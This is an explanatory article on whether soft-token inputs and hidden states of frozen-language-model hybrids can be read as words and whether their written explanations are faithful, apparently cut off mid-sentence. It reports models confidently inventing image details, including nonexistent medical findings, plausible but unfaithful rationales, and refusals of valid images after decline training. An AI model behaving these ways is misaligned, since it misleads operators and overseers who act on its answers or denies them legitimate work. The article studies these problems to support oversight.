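# Interpretability of hybrid systems that attach trained encoders to frozen language models

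## What is a trained encoder on a frozen language model, and what would count as a readable explanation?

A large language model takes in and produces text, but much of the data that people want to ask about comes in other forms, such as motion sensor readings, radio channel measurements, graphs of linked records, and photographs. One way to handle such data is to train a small neural network, the encoder, to turn it into vectors (lists of numbers) of the same length as those the language model uses for words. Engineers then feed these vectors to the model alongside a written question. They call the model frozen because its weights, the billions of numbers it learned in earlier training on text, do not change. Training takes relatively little computation because only the small encoder needs it, and the model keeps its skill with text.

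It also makes the system hard to check. The added vectors are not words, so people can't read them like a prompt. The model can write a fluent explanation of its answer, but it may have little to do with the data or with the process that produced the answer.

### From an ankle sensor to an answer

*SensorLLM* (Li, Deldari and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this type that uses data from body-worn sensors to recognise what people are doing. One input is a series of 32 readings from one axis of an accelerometer on the left ankle, covering 0.62 seconds. The values start near −9.8, fall to −15.5 about halfway through and rise to −5.6 at the end.

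The system first rescales the window by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The encoder, a pretrained time-series network called Chronos, then turns the window into 33 vectors of 1,024 numbers, with one vector for each reading and one for an end marker. A projector, here two layers of weights with a simple nonlinear function between them, maps each vector to 4,096 numbers, the vector length that the language model LLaMA3-8B uses. The 33 results are soft tokens, and two extra vectors mark where the channel starts and ends. Because the rescaling removes the window's average level and spread, the soft tokens cannot contain them, so Li and colleagues supply both separately when the task is to recognise an activity.

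A question such as "What trend changes can be seen in the data?" enters the model separately, as text. A tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model has a table that stores an embedding, a row of 4,096 numbers, for each token in its vocabulary. Text can only supply rows of this table, of which LLaMA3-8B has about 128,000, but a soft token can lie anywhere in the embedding space. *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (Merullo, Castricato and colleagues, 2022) defines soft prompts as vectors in the embedding space that correspond to no word token.

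In the notation of Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, who work with images, the complete input is

x = [p₁, …, pₘ, e₁, …, eₙ], where pᵢ = proj(vᵢ).

Here the vᵢ are the encoder's vectors, the pᵢ are the soft tokens and the eⱼ are the embeddings of the question. This sequence passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from earlier positions into each position, and a feed-forward network transforms the result. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. Because attention carries information forward, the hidden states at the question's words soon contain information about the ankle too.

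The system's output depends on its last component, the head. A language head turns the final hidden state into one score for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities, from which the next token is chosen. Repeating this process produces a text. For the ankle window, the text lists rises and falls with their times, then summarizes the overall trend as ascending.

For activity recognition, Li and colleagues instead use a task head, a trained layer with one output per activity, of which there are twelve in the dataset with the ankle sensor. The input grows to 100 readings on each of 15 channels, which makes 1,545 vectors including the markers. The task head takes only the hidden state of the last position and outputs twelve probabilities, for jogging, cycling, climbing stairs and so on, but no words. A task head also suits systems that must output a forecast or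 a control action for a network.

### Training through a model that does not change

Suppose that each training example pairs some data with a target text y₁, …, y_T. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

L(φ) = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where φ stands for the trainable weights: those of the projector, the encoder or both. The sum runs over the target text only, and the question contributes nothing to it. If the system gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6. With a task head the loss shrinks to a single term, minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct activity.

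The trainable weights sit at the bottom of the stack and the loss at the top, with the frozen model in between. Training uses the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each trainable weight changed slightly. Backpropagation computes it from the top down with the chain rule, and the frozen weights act as fixed multipliers. At the bottom of the frozen model, this gives ∂L/∂pᵢ, which is how a small change in each soft token would affect the loss. Backpropagation then continues into the projector, and the optimiser updates only φ.

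In a toy example with one weight on each side, the frozen model multiplies its input by 3 and the projector multiplies its input by φ, which starts at 1. For a data value of 2, the output is 3 × 1 × 2 = 6, and the target is 12. With squared error as the loss, the gradient for φ is 2 × (6 − 12) × 3 × 2 = −72, where the factor of 3 is the frozen weight. One gradient step with a learning rate of 0.01 moves φ to 1.72 and the output to 10.32, while the frozen weight stays at 3.

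Neither loss includes a term for whether a person could understand the soft tokens. The encoder can place them anywhere in the embedding space, as long as the system outputs the right text or label.

### Origin and spread

Prompt tuning was a direct forerunner. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, placed trainable vectors P before the embedded text X, fed [P; X] to a frozen model and updated only P, training a separate set for each task. They also looked up the words nearest to the learned vectors. When they initialized the vectors with the names of the task's classes, those names typically remained the nearest words after training. Beyond that, they did not find the prompts interpretable.

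The same year, *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues, 2021) made the prefix depend on an input. Its system, Frozen, turned each image into two vectors. The researchers trained the image encoder from scratch on about three million captioned images, passing gradients through a frozen language model with 7 billion weights. Frozen correctly answered 29.5% of questions about images, a task it had not been trained on. When they also fine-tuned the language model, accuracy was lower, at 24.0%, which they attributed to the small supply of captioned images compared with text.

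As a further control, they trained a "blind" version on blacked-out images, and it still scored 26.2%. Seeing the images therefore added about three percentage points in that test, so a correct answer was weak evidence that the image had influenced it.

Merullo and colleagues trained only a single linear layer between a frozen image encoder and the frozen language model GPT-J. The resulting captions were competitive with those of MAGMA, a similar system that also tunes the image encoder and adds trained layers to the language model.

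The design has since spread to sensors, graphs (where the soft tokens are called graph tokens) and communication networks. *Large Language Model-based Optimization for Wireless Communication* (Sohaib, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists "representation encoding within trainable neural pipelines" among the main architectures in its field. *Synergizing Wireless Foundation Models and LLMs* (2026) describes one such system, which feeds vectors made from radio-channel measurements to a frozen GPT-2. The system keeps the language head but restricts the output to a small set of tokens for each task, so it cannot output an explanation.

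### Full freezing and LoRA

Many systems that go by the name "frozen" contain small trained additions inside the language model. The best-known kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave a weight matrix W₀ as it is and add the product of two thin trainable matrices:

h = W₀x + BAx.

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns and the inner dimension of BA is 8, B and A together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. B starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged until training updates B. After training, engineers can add BA to W₀ and store the sum. The deployed model's weights then differ from the original's, even though W₀ stayed fixed during training.

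*LWMa* (2026) reports that a wireless channel predictor called LLM4CP freezes most of its language model's weights, and that another wireless system, which handles several tasks with one shared model, uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

Li and colleagues state that SensorLLM's language model stays frozen, yet they report 535.9 million trainable weights for the stage that teaches description and 10.5 million for the activity stage. The projector accounts for about 10.5 million. The other 525 million or so in the description stage match the size of LLaMA3-8B's embedding table (128,256 rows of 4,096 numbers), so the table was probably trainable then.

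If the language model is fully frozen, any new behaviour must come from the input, and investigators can run ordinary sentences through the same model and use the resulting vectors as reference points for the soft tokens. With LoRA, the altered weights may handle part of the data processing and may also change how the model treats plain text, so vectors from the original model may no longer be valid reference points.

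### Soft tokens, hidden states and rationales

An investigator can try to read the soft tokens, the hidden states, or the rationale, which is the text the model writes to justify its answer. Soft tokens and hidden states are vectors, and the usual tool for reading them is a lens, which labels a vector with the words or sentences whose own vectors are most similar to it. The rationale is already text, so it needs no tool. Successfully reading one of the three implies little about the others, as some hypothetical variants of the ankle system show.

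Suppose that the soft tokens around the dip in the readings lie close to the embeddings of "drop" and "falling", while the later hidden states resemble no word and a task head outputs a bare class number. Here only the soft tokens are readable. The class names in Lester and colleagues' prompts come near to this case: the vectors had recognisable neighbours, and the model's output was a label without reasons. (Those vectors encoded a task, though, and no data.)

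The soft tokens might instead resemble no words, while "falling" appears in the hidden states several layers later, again with a task head at the end. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) found this split between soft tokens and inner layers in an image system with a fully frozen GPT-J. They mapped each soft token to its five nearest words and scored how well the words matched the image. The real soft tokens scored 19.17 and random vectors 19.22, a difference well within chance.

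They found individual units inside the model that respond to particular image content and push the output towards related words. One unit in layer 14 responded to horses and promoted the words "horses", "racing" and "ponies". Switching off up to 6,400 of the highest-ranked units cut the probability of the caption's main noun by 80% on average. Switching off the same number of random units in the same layers barely changed it, so the translation into words happened within the frozen model. Whether an image vector counts as readable also depends on the lens used to interpret it. Krojer and colleagues rate 68% of image vectors as readable with their lens, against 32% and 24% with two older ones.

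In the last variant, an investigator can't read anything in the vectors with any lens, but a language head produces a readable sentence describing how the foot hits the ground and then swings forward. Even when both are readable, the sentence may not match the vectors. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) tests how multimodal models reason about small differences between images. It distinguishes "perceptual blindness", where the model misses the visual evidence, from a dissociation between perception and reasoning, where the written reasoning doesn't match what the model detected.

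### Readable, plausible and faithful

Suppose the ankle system answers "jogging" and adds that a sharp dip followed by a steady climb is typical of a running step. This explanation is readable because a person can find the dip and the climb in the data, and plausible because it sounds right. It is faithful only if the dip and the climb influenced the answer. The system might have used only the window's variance, in which case the explanation would describe the data correctly but misstate why the system answered "jogging".

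Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. They point out that a generator trained on human-written explanations learns to produce plausible explanations, which may not be faithful. The language objective has the same weakness because it trains the system to match target texts about the data, which don't describe how the system reaches its answers.

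Asking people to rate explanations does not show whether the explanations are faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who already understood the model would need no explanation. Better decisions by users are also weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the system and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reaches its answers.

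Operators need faithful explanations because they act on them. If a network controller reroutes traffic and the explanation given is congestion on one link, an engineer may pay for more capacity there. If a faulty sensor caused the decision, the money is wasted and the fault remains. An overseer has to predict what the system will do in untested conditions, which requires knowing the real causes of its behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because the judge takes it for the model's reasoning.

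The gap can be very wide. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested leading commercial models, which are not frozen hybrids, on questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time, including medical findings in scans that did not exist. On six standard benchmarks, four of these models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without any images. An operator would not be able to tell from the score or the rationale that an upload had failed.

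*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports a method that reduces the problem by training only small adapters in the language model. Across ten base models, it lowered the rate of such answers on missing or wrong images from 45–88% to 3–18%, but it also caused some refusals on valid images.

Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires changing the input. For the ankle system, one could flatten the dip and see whether the probability of "jogging" falls. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) ran a coarser test of this kind on ten general-purpose vision-language models. They withheld one input, such as a film's poster or plot summary, asked the model to predict its answer with both inputs, and then supplied the missing one. For films, restoring the missing input changed the model's answer in a median of 70.1% of cases. Models predicted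 a change in a median of at most 9.6% of cases on each of the four tasks.

Such tests measure behaviour and do not reveal the computation behind it. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, and propose grading how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task and range of inputs. The available measures of faithfulness are still poor. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) altered the facts that text-only models rely on, so that they knew the reason for each answer in advance. They then checked whether seven common metrics scored the true reason above a false one, and found that all seven often did no better than chance.

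## Can the encoder's vectors be read as words, and does the model use what is read?

Researchers use three main lenses to find which words, if any, a soft token resembles. Each lens compares the token with a different set of vectors, and the lenses can produce opposite results on the same data. Nearly all the evidence comes from images. Below, "image vector" means either a soft token made from an image patch or the hidden state at that token's position after one of the language model's layers.

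### Three lenses

The simplest lens looks up the nearest words in the table of input embeddings. For an image vector h and the embedding e of each token in the vocabulary, it computes the cosine similarity

cos(h, e) = (h · e) / (‖h‖ ‖e‖),

which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The labels are the tokens with the highest scores, usually the top five. Lester and colleagues read their trained prompts this way.

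The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, uses the language head early, on a hidden state from before the last layer:

p = softmax(W · Norm(h)),

where Norm is the model's final rescaling step, W is the head's weight matrix and p holds one probability per vocabulary token. The most probable tokens become the labels. Because the head learned to predict the next token, these labels often name what might come next instead of what is there. Krojer and colleagues give an example from an image of printed words. On a patch where their own lens returns "couch", the logit lens returns "potato".

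Their lens, LatentLens, compares image vectors with the hidden states of words in context. Unlike a word's row in the input table, these states depend on the words before it. To collect them, Krojer and colleagues ran 2.99 million short descriptions of image regions from the Visual Genome dataset through the language model. They stored the words' hidden states at eight layers, keeping at most 20 examples of each vocabulary token per layer. To label an image vector, the lens finds the five stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity to it and returns them with the descriptions they came from, whereas a verbaliser would write a new sentence. The search covers all eight layers, so a soft token at the input can match a word from layer 16.

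A toy version of the ankle system shows how the first lens can fail where the third succeeds. Suppose each of the model's vectors has three numbers, and the soft token for the dip in the readings is p = (1, 2, 2). The input table has three words. Every vector has magnitude 3, so each cosine is the dot product divided by 9.

| Comparison vector | Values | Cosine with p |
|---|---|---|
| "falling", input table | (2, −2, 1) | 0.00 |
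| "purple", input table | (1, −2, 2) | 0.11 |
| "chair", input table | (2, −1, −2) | −0.44 |
| "falling" in "the readings were falling", layer 8 | (2, 1, 2) | 0.89 |
| "chair" in "a purple chair", layer 8 | (2, 2, −1) | 0.44 |

For the same soft token, the first lens returns "purple" with a similarity of 0.11, which is useless, while LatentLens returns "falling" and the sentence around it. The lenses differ only in which version of each word's vector they compare with the token.

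Real cases look much like this, but with lower similarities. For one randomly chosen soft token in a system that joins the image encoder CLIP to LLaMA3-8B, the input table gave "planted" and two fragments of words, and the logit lens gave unusable strings. LatentLens returned phrases about a square table, a white tablecloth and a wooden table. In the middle of the model, the best matches in several of the systems cluster around cosines of 0.15–0.2 and 0.35–0.4.

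### How much LatentLens can read

Krojer and colleagues built nine systems by pairing each of three frozen language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B) with each of three frozen image encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). They trained only the projector, on about 96,000 pairs of images and long captions. CLIP and SigLIP had been trained on images paired with text, but DINOv2 had been trained on images alone. If DINOv2's vectors end up near words, either the projector put them there or images and language share some structure.

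Krojer and colleagues also tested six released models with 7 to 72 billion weights. Developers of such models usually fine-tune the language model at some stage. Krojer and colleagues therefore ran the descriptions for Qwen2-VL-7B, the released model they studied most closely, through its own fine-tuned language model.

To score the lenses, the researchers drew 100 image patches per system and asked GPT-5 whether the one-word labels fitted. They gave it the five labels and the image, with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours. GPT-5 could accept a label as concrete (it names something visible in the box), abstract (it names a related idea, quality or activity) or global (it names something elsewhere in the image). A vector counted as readable if GPT-5 accepted at least one of its five labels. The researchers left out the sentences that LatentLens retrieves, because in trials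 these led GPT-5 to find links that weren't there. The reported percentages are therefore based on single words.

The researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves, and the judge agreed with them in 84.4%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.68. Its formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. The two reported figures imply a p_e of about 51%, so the judge covers about two thirds of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. That is good enough to compare lenses that differ by 36 points or more, though not to settle small differences between models.

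With LatentLens, an average of 68% of image vectors were readable across all 15 systems and every layer tested. The averages for the two older methods were 32% with the input embeddings and 24% with the logit lens. Both depend heavily on the model, so testing only one model with them could mislead an investigator about whether image vectors are readable. With the input embeddings, between 34% and 62% were readable in the systems built on OLMo, but fewer than 20% in those built on Qwen2. With the logit lens, fewer than 25% were readable in the early layers of all nine frozen systems, but 60–80% were readable near the end of the OLMo ones.

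With LatentLens, between 60% and 85% of image vectors could be read as words at every layer in most of the nine frozen systems. The share varied more among the released models. It averaged 86% for Molmo-7B-D and 78% for Molmo-72B, and was 55–62% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. It was only 33–35% for the two released models with 32 and 34 billion weights, and Krojer and colleagues do not know why.

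For four of the frozen systems, they also report readability averaged over the layers, alongside GPT-4o's rating of caption quality from 1 to 10.

| Frozen language model and encoder | Logit lens | LatentLens | Caption score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B + SigLIP | 7.1% | 62.3% | 6.95 |
| LLaMA3-8B + DINOv2 | 7.2% | 77.4% | 4.46 |
| Qwen2-7B + SigLIP | 10.8% | 74.3% | 6.77 |
| OLMo-7B + CLIP | 34.3% | 72.3% | 6.60 |

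The most readable of the four systems writes the worst captions. Readable vectors evidently do not guarantee that the model describes the image well.

### Why the input embeddings miss so much

Krojer and colleagues found that soft tokens mostly resemble representations of words from later layers, even though they enter the model alongside the input embeddings. In the system that joins OLMo to SigLIP, most of the stored vectors nearest to soft tokens at the input came from layer 8. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, the nearest ones came from layer 16, whichever layer the image vector came from. All six released models showed a similar jump to later layers at the input.

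They explain the jump by how little the frozen model changes the image vectors. Through the middle layers, an image vector's cosine similarity to its original soft token often stays above 0.8. For text, the similarity often falls below 0.4 by layer 4, as context is added to each word's vector. The image encoder has already mixed information from across the image, so the soft tokens start in a state that word vectors reach only after several layers.

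Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion with a different method in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* They worked mainly with LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose language model is fine-tuned, and trained versions in which the image vectors skip the first layers. When the vectors entered at layer 4 or 5, the model averaged 53.2 and 53.3 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 52.7 for the original. Entry at layer 10 lowered the average to 51.3. The early layers seem to do little useful processing of image vectors.

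Their main finding is that the soft tokens of a single image fall into three kinds when grouped by similarity. "Sink" tokens are almost identical from one image to the next, with cosine similarities above 0.95, and include the ones on which the language model later concentrates attention regardless of content. "Dead" tokens, about 30% of the total, also repeat across images but receive little attention, and their nearest input embeddings are punctuation or pieces of words. The remaining 60% or so, the "alive" tokens, lie near the text embeddings and vary with the image. Krojer and colleagues noticed something similar in their own systems, where unreadable image vectors often shared the same nearest words and often came from the background. If the sink and dead tokens carry no information about the image, we should not expect any lens to read them, and a lens that scored 100% of tokens as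 readable would be suspicious.

A single alive token can also hold more than one word's worth of content. Fan and colleagues drew objects small enough to fit in one patch and asked the model for each object's name, colour and count. The model recognised six of the objects, and for five of those it also gave the correct colour and count. A lens that returned only "bus" for such a vector would be correct but would miss the colour and count.

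An earlier result seems to contradict all this. Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, fed images, video and audio to frozen language models of up to 7 billion weights and found that each kind of data occupied its own narrow region of the vector space, separate from text. In Vicuna-7B, the average vector of an image, video or audio clip had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the average vector of text. Researchers call this separation a modality gap and had already described it in models like CLIP, which learn from images and text together. Shukor and Cord concluded that images, video and audio cannot be completely translated into text tokens.

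The two results are compatible because they come from different measurements. Shukor and Cord's main measure averages all the vectors in each sequence and compares how far apart the averages are. A lens finds the word closest to a single vector, however far away that word is. An image vector can have a cosine of 0.35 with "clocks" and 0.1 with nearly everything else, so a lens can read it as "clocks" even though it is far from most text. Shukor and Cord also found that the two kinds of vector become more similar inside the model. In Vicuna, their similarity rose to about 0.45 just after the attention step within a layer, before the result is added to the running hidden state.

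Krojer and colleagues write that papers on the narrow regions had wrongly convinced them early on that image vectors would have no meaningful neighbours, which delayed the simple test by months. After their own experiments, they would no longer say with confidence that different kinds of data occupy separate narrow regions.

### How far to trust the 68%

How strictly matches are scored affects the result at least as much as the choice of lens. Fan and colleagues used the input-embedding lens, as Krojer and colleagues did for their 32%, but counted a soft token on an object as correct only if its top five words included the object's annotated label. About 2% of the tokens on objects passed at the input, rising to about 10% after layer 7. If an image patch showing a horse returned "brown" or "hair", Krojer and colleagues would count it as a match, but Fan and colleagues would not. The models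 also differ, but a gap this large comes mostly from the scoring.

Accepting any one of five words makes a lucky match more likely. If each word had a 10% chance of fitting a patch by luck, and the five were independent, the chance of at least one fit would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The judge's instructions also make lucky matches easier, because they allow an abstract match for anything related to the region or the whole image, and a global match for things outside the box. Concrete matches still made up 65–75% of the accepted words, but many of the most common accepted words, such as "white", "black", "background" and "foreground", fit many photographs.

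The descriptions that supply the comparison vectors also matter, though their number is not critical. In three of the frozen systems, keeping only 1% of the stored vectors lowered average readability from 72% to 67%, and keeping 0.1% lowered it to 58%. The content of the descriptions may be critical, because Visual Genome describes photographs and the lens can therefore only return words that people use for photographs, for any vector. Nouns make up 45–50% of the matches, and Krojer and colleagues suspect this partly reflects how the descriptions were written. They warn that the lens may work less well on subjects the collection covers poorly, such as scientific images.

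A test on random vectors would show how much of the 68% comes from luck and common words. Schwettmann and colleagues ran such a test with the input embeddings, but Krojer and colleagues report none for LatentLens. The closest substitute is a measurement after 100 training steps, when the projector had seen only 800 examples. At that point the judge accepted 11.7% of the image vectors in the OLMo and CLIP system, compared with 71.3% at the end of training. A rate of about 12% would be expected if each of the five words had a 2.5% chance of fitting, since 1 − 0.975⁵ is 0.12. On this evidence, most of the 68% does not come from luck or common words.

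However, an untrained projector may be too easy a control. Its vectors may have arbitrary neighbours, whereas a trained projector may move all its vectors towards common photographic words. When Krojer and colleagues trained a projector only to answer "top" or "bottom", about 38% of its image vectors still passed, on generic words such as "upper" and "background". A stricter control would take the five words found for a patch in one image and ask the judge whether they fit a patch in another image. Subtracting that rate from 68% would give the share of vectors whose words are specific to their own image.

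Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, used a control closer to this one. They studied models trained on a mixture of speech and text, so the language model was neither frozen nor separate from the speech input. They tested whether the hidden states during a spoken word match the written word, comparing each correct word with 20 others of similar frequency. In their main model, the correct word appeared among the top ten, at some layer and some moment of the word, in 62% of cases with the logit lens and 68% with a version of LatentLens. The other words scored far lower.

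Those figures came from short synthetic prompts. On recordings of natural speech, the logit lens found 72% of the words and LatentLens only 40%. Sternberg and colleagues averaged all occurrences of a word into one comparison vector per layer, which may have weakened LatentLens. Even so, LatentLens's large advantage on images may not carry over to other data.

### Does the model use what a lens reads?

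A label can be correct without affecting the output. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that, with the logit lens, a word that ranks first at layer 10 may be overwritten by later layers, and information the model relies on may never rank first. Krojer and colleagues did not establish whether the words that LatentLens finds affect what the model writes. They list this as a limitation, and when a reviewer asked how anyone could know that the labels influence the model, their short answer was that they don't know. They had begun an experiment that set about 30% of the image vectors to zero, either readable or unreadable ones, to see which loss hurt captions more, but they dropped it after some of the language models behaved strangely.

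One reason for caution is that two sets of soft tokens can have identical labels but different effects on the model. Cosine similarity ignores length, so if every soft token shrinks to a hundredth of its length, a cosine lens assigns exactly the same labels at the input. When Fan and colleagues shrank the image vectors entering their model by this much, the early layers began to transform them the way they transform text, and the model's visual understanding got worse.

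The first causal evidence came from the 2023 study by Schwettmann and colleagues, who started from the caption and worked backwards. The frozen GPT-J has about 459,000 units in its feed-forward networks. For the first noun in each caption, they scored every unit by

g = z × ∂y/∂z,

where z is the unit's activation and y is the score that the model gave the noun. The product is large when the unit is active and a small change in it would change the noun's score. They then passed each top unit's output weights through the language head to see which words it promotes. About half of the top 100 units per image promoted mostly real English words, and these words fitted the image almost as well as the model's own captions did. On a standard measure of fit between text and image they scored 23.43, against 23.62 for the captions and 21.74 for words taken from the units of other images.

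They called these units multimodal neurons. Switching off about 1.4% of all units sharply lowered the noun's probability, so units of this kind do affect the caption. It is less clear whether they affect only the object that the noun names. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (Sato and Takagi, 2025) repeated the selection method in MiniGPT-4, an image system built on Llama-2, and added noise to the chosen units. The target object tended to disappear from captions, but so did other objects, and the caption for a photograph of a bear became a row of Rs.

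Sato and Takagi got cleaner results by painting the object out of the image and choosing units whose activity changed. When they added noise to those units, the model described a photograph of a bedroom as a room with a wooden floor and a large window, and didn't mention a bed. Units inside the language model therefore carry specific image content into the caption. But neither study changed a soft token based on the word a lens assigned to it, so neither shows that the model uses what those words describe.

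Removing whole soft tokens comes a little closer to testing whether the model uses what is read. When Fan and colleagues deleted the dead tokens at the input, the benchmark average rose from 52.7 to 53.7. Deleting the same number of other tokens lowered it to 50.1, with the largest loss on tasks that require finding an object in the image. Deleting the sink tokens made no difference. At least as groups, then, only the tokens with readable content were needed to maintain performance. The experiment does not show whether the model uses an alive token for the property identified with a lens or for some other property of the same patch.

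In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) tested for specific properties and examined the models' errors. They asked two released models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs. When a model calls a red traffic light green, either the red never reached its image vectors or it did and the model failed to use it. In both models the image comes before the question, so the image vectors cannot contain information from the question.

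To tell the two kinds of error apart, they applied the logit lens to the image vectors inside the object's outline at every layer. They ranked the whole vocabulary, not just the top words, and computed the share of rival values that ranked below the correct one. If "red" ranked above five of six other colours, the score was 5/6. A simple classifier trained on annotated photographs used the scores from all layers to decide whether the correct value was present. A second classifier, based on attention, checked whether the model had located the object. On test cases with known answers, the two classifiers together achieved an area under the ROC curve of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

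The classifiers found the correct value in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Because classifiers make mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also derived a lower bound on the true share of errors with unused evidence:

share ≥ 1 − P(nothing found) / P(nothing found after adding noise to the object).

Adding noise simulates cases where the evidence is missing, which gives an estimate of how often the classifiers correctly find nothing. They found nothing in 15.6% of LLaVA's errors. If they find nothing in about 69% of noisy images, the bound is 1 − 0.156/0.69, or roughly 77%. The reported bounds are 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. Both assume that the classifiers find nothing at least as often in images whose evidence is truly absent from the vectors as in noisy images.

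Veikherman and colleagues then strengthened the attention from the text to the object's region at every layer. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the classifiers had found the evidence and 12% of the other errors, which supports the diagnosis. Still, about three quarters of the errors with evidence remained, and someone must mark the object before the method can be used.

"Found" is also a weaker standard than "readable". The score depends only on the order of the candidates, so if "red" ranks 5,000th in the vocabulary and every other colour ranks lower, the score is still 1. A person looking at the top five words would see nothing about colour. The result shows that information which a trained classifier can recover from the vectors often does not reach the answer. Someone using a lens to check a model may therefore find the correct label on an image vector even though the model does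 not use it to answer.

A direct test of the labels is still missing. Krojer and colleagues suggest pushing image vectors towards different neighbours to see whether the caption or answer changes to match. They expect it often would.

### Sensor and network data

As of December 2026, no published study appears to apply any of the three lenses to individual soft tokens made from sensor readings or network measurements. The nearest case is *Lapras* (2026), which describes a language model for time series that reasons in vectors instead of written words. The paper applies the logit lens to these vectors to count how many vocabulary tokens score highly for each one. But the model produces the vectors itself while reasoning, so the measurement does not cover the encoder's output, and the count does not show whether the tokens describe the data. Shukor and Cord passed audio vectors through the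 language head of a frozen model, but compared only the overall distributions, without judging the words for any one vector.

Applying LatentLens to the ankle system would first require a new collection of sentences about rises, dips, periods and noise. If the embedding table changed during the description stage, as the number of trainable weights suggests, the comparison vectors would have to come from the model after that stage. Scoring might be easier than for images, because the numbers in a window determine whether it rises or falls. No judge would be needed to decide whether "falling" fits, and a matched control would only require swapping the labels of two windows. The causal test would also be simple to set up. One could move the soft tokens at the dip towards "rising" and check whether the written trend, or the probability of "jogging", changes.

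## Does the training objective decide whether the vectors stay readable?

Krojer and colleagues found mostly readable image vectors in nine frozen systems, all of which had learned to write long captions. In many systems for sensors and networks, the trainable parts instead learn only from a class label, a forecast or a control action. A simple mathematical argument shows that vectors trained this way need not end up near words. The experimental evidence is thin, and most of it comes from images.

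### Directions that do not affect the loss

Take one soft token p with 4,096 numbers, and suppose that it affects the loss only through 40 label scores, each a weighted sum of those numbers. Then

s = Wp,

where W has 40 rows and 4,096 columns. If n is any vector for which Wn = 0, then W(p + n) = Wp. Adding n to the soft token changes no score, so the loss stays the same. Forty scores can restrict at most 40 independent directions, which leaves at least 4,056 along which the soft token can move freely.

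In the toy version of the ankle system, a lens's label can change completely while the output stays the same. The soft token for the dip was (1, 2, 2), and LatentLens matched it to "falling", (2, 1, 2), with a cosine of 0.89. Suppose the task head uses only the second number, so the score for "jogging" is 2. Adding (1, 0, −3) to the soft token gives (2, 2, −1). The score is still 2, but the soft token is now identical to the stored vector for "chair", so LatentLens would label it "chair".

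A loss on long descriptions constrains the soft token more. At each position of the target text, the language head has to score the correct token above the other plausible ones. If there are 25 plausible tokens at each position and the description has 167 tokens, the loss depends on 4,175 scores. That is more than the number of entries in the soft token, so the count no longer guarantees a free direction, along which the soft token can change without affecting the loss. Some free directions probably remain, because many of the scores rise and fall together. But captions for different images use different words, so a direction that is free for one caption may matter for another. With a linear task head, a direction that is free for one example is free for all.

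A direction can affect the text without being readable. Concluding that the vectors are readable also requires assuming that the easiest way to make a frozen model write "falling" is to feed it something like its own vector for "falling". This is plausible because the model can already turn that vector into suitable text, but other vectors might work as well.

The argument is also limited because real models are not linear. The count of free directions still holds for very small steps, because 40 scores have only 40 rows of derivatives. But those directions change as the vector moves, so a long step, such as the one from "falling" to "chair", may well change the scores.

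The argument also shows only that a task objective allows unreadable vectors, and training might not produce them. In the linear model, the gradient is

∂L/∂p = Wᵀ ∂L/∂s,

which is a combination of the rows of W and so is at right angles to every free direction. Plain gradient descent never moves the soft token along a free direction, and that part of the vector keeps its starting value. (Common optimisers such as Adam rescale each number separately, so they follow this rule only roughly.) The starting point therefore matters a great deal. A projector with random starting weights begins with unreadable vectors, and label training does nothing to make the free part readable. Vectors that start as words may stay near them, as the class names in Lester and colleagues' prompts did.

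### What learned prompts showed

The classic demonstration concerns learned prompts like those of Lester and colleagues. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, asked whether a prompt could solve one task while its nearest words described something else. They used a frozen GPT-2 with 774 million weights and five text classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. As decoys they chose 62 irrelevant texts, including instructions for other tasks and random sentences. They then trained each prompt p with the loss

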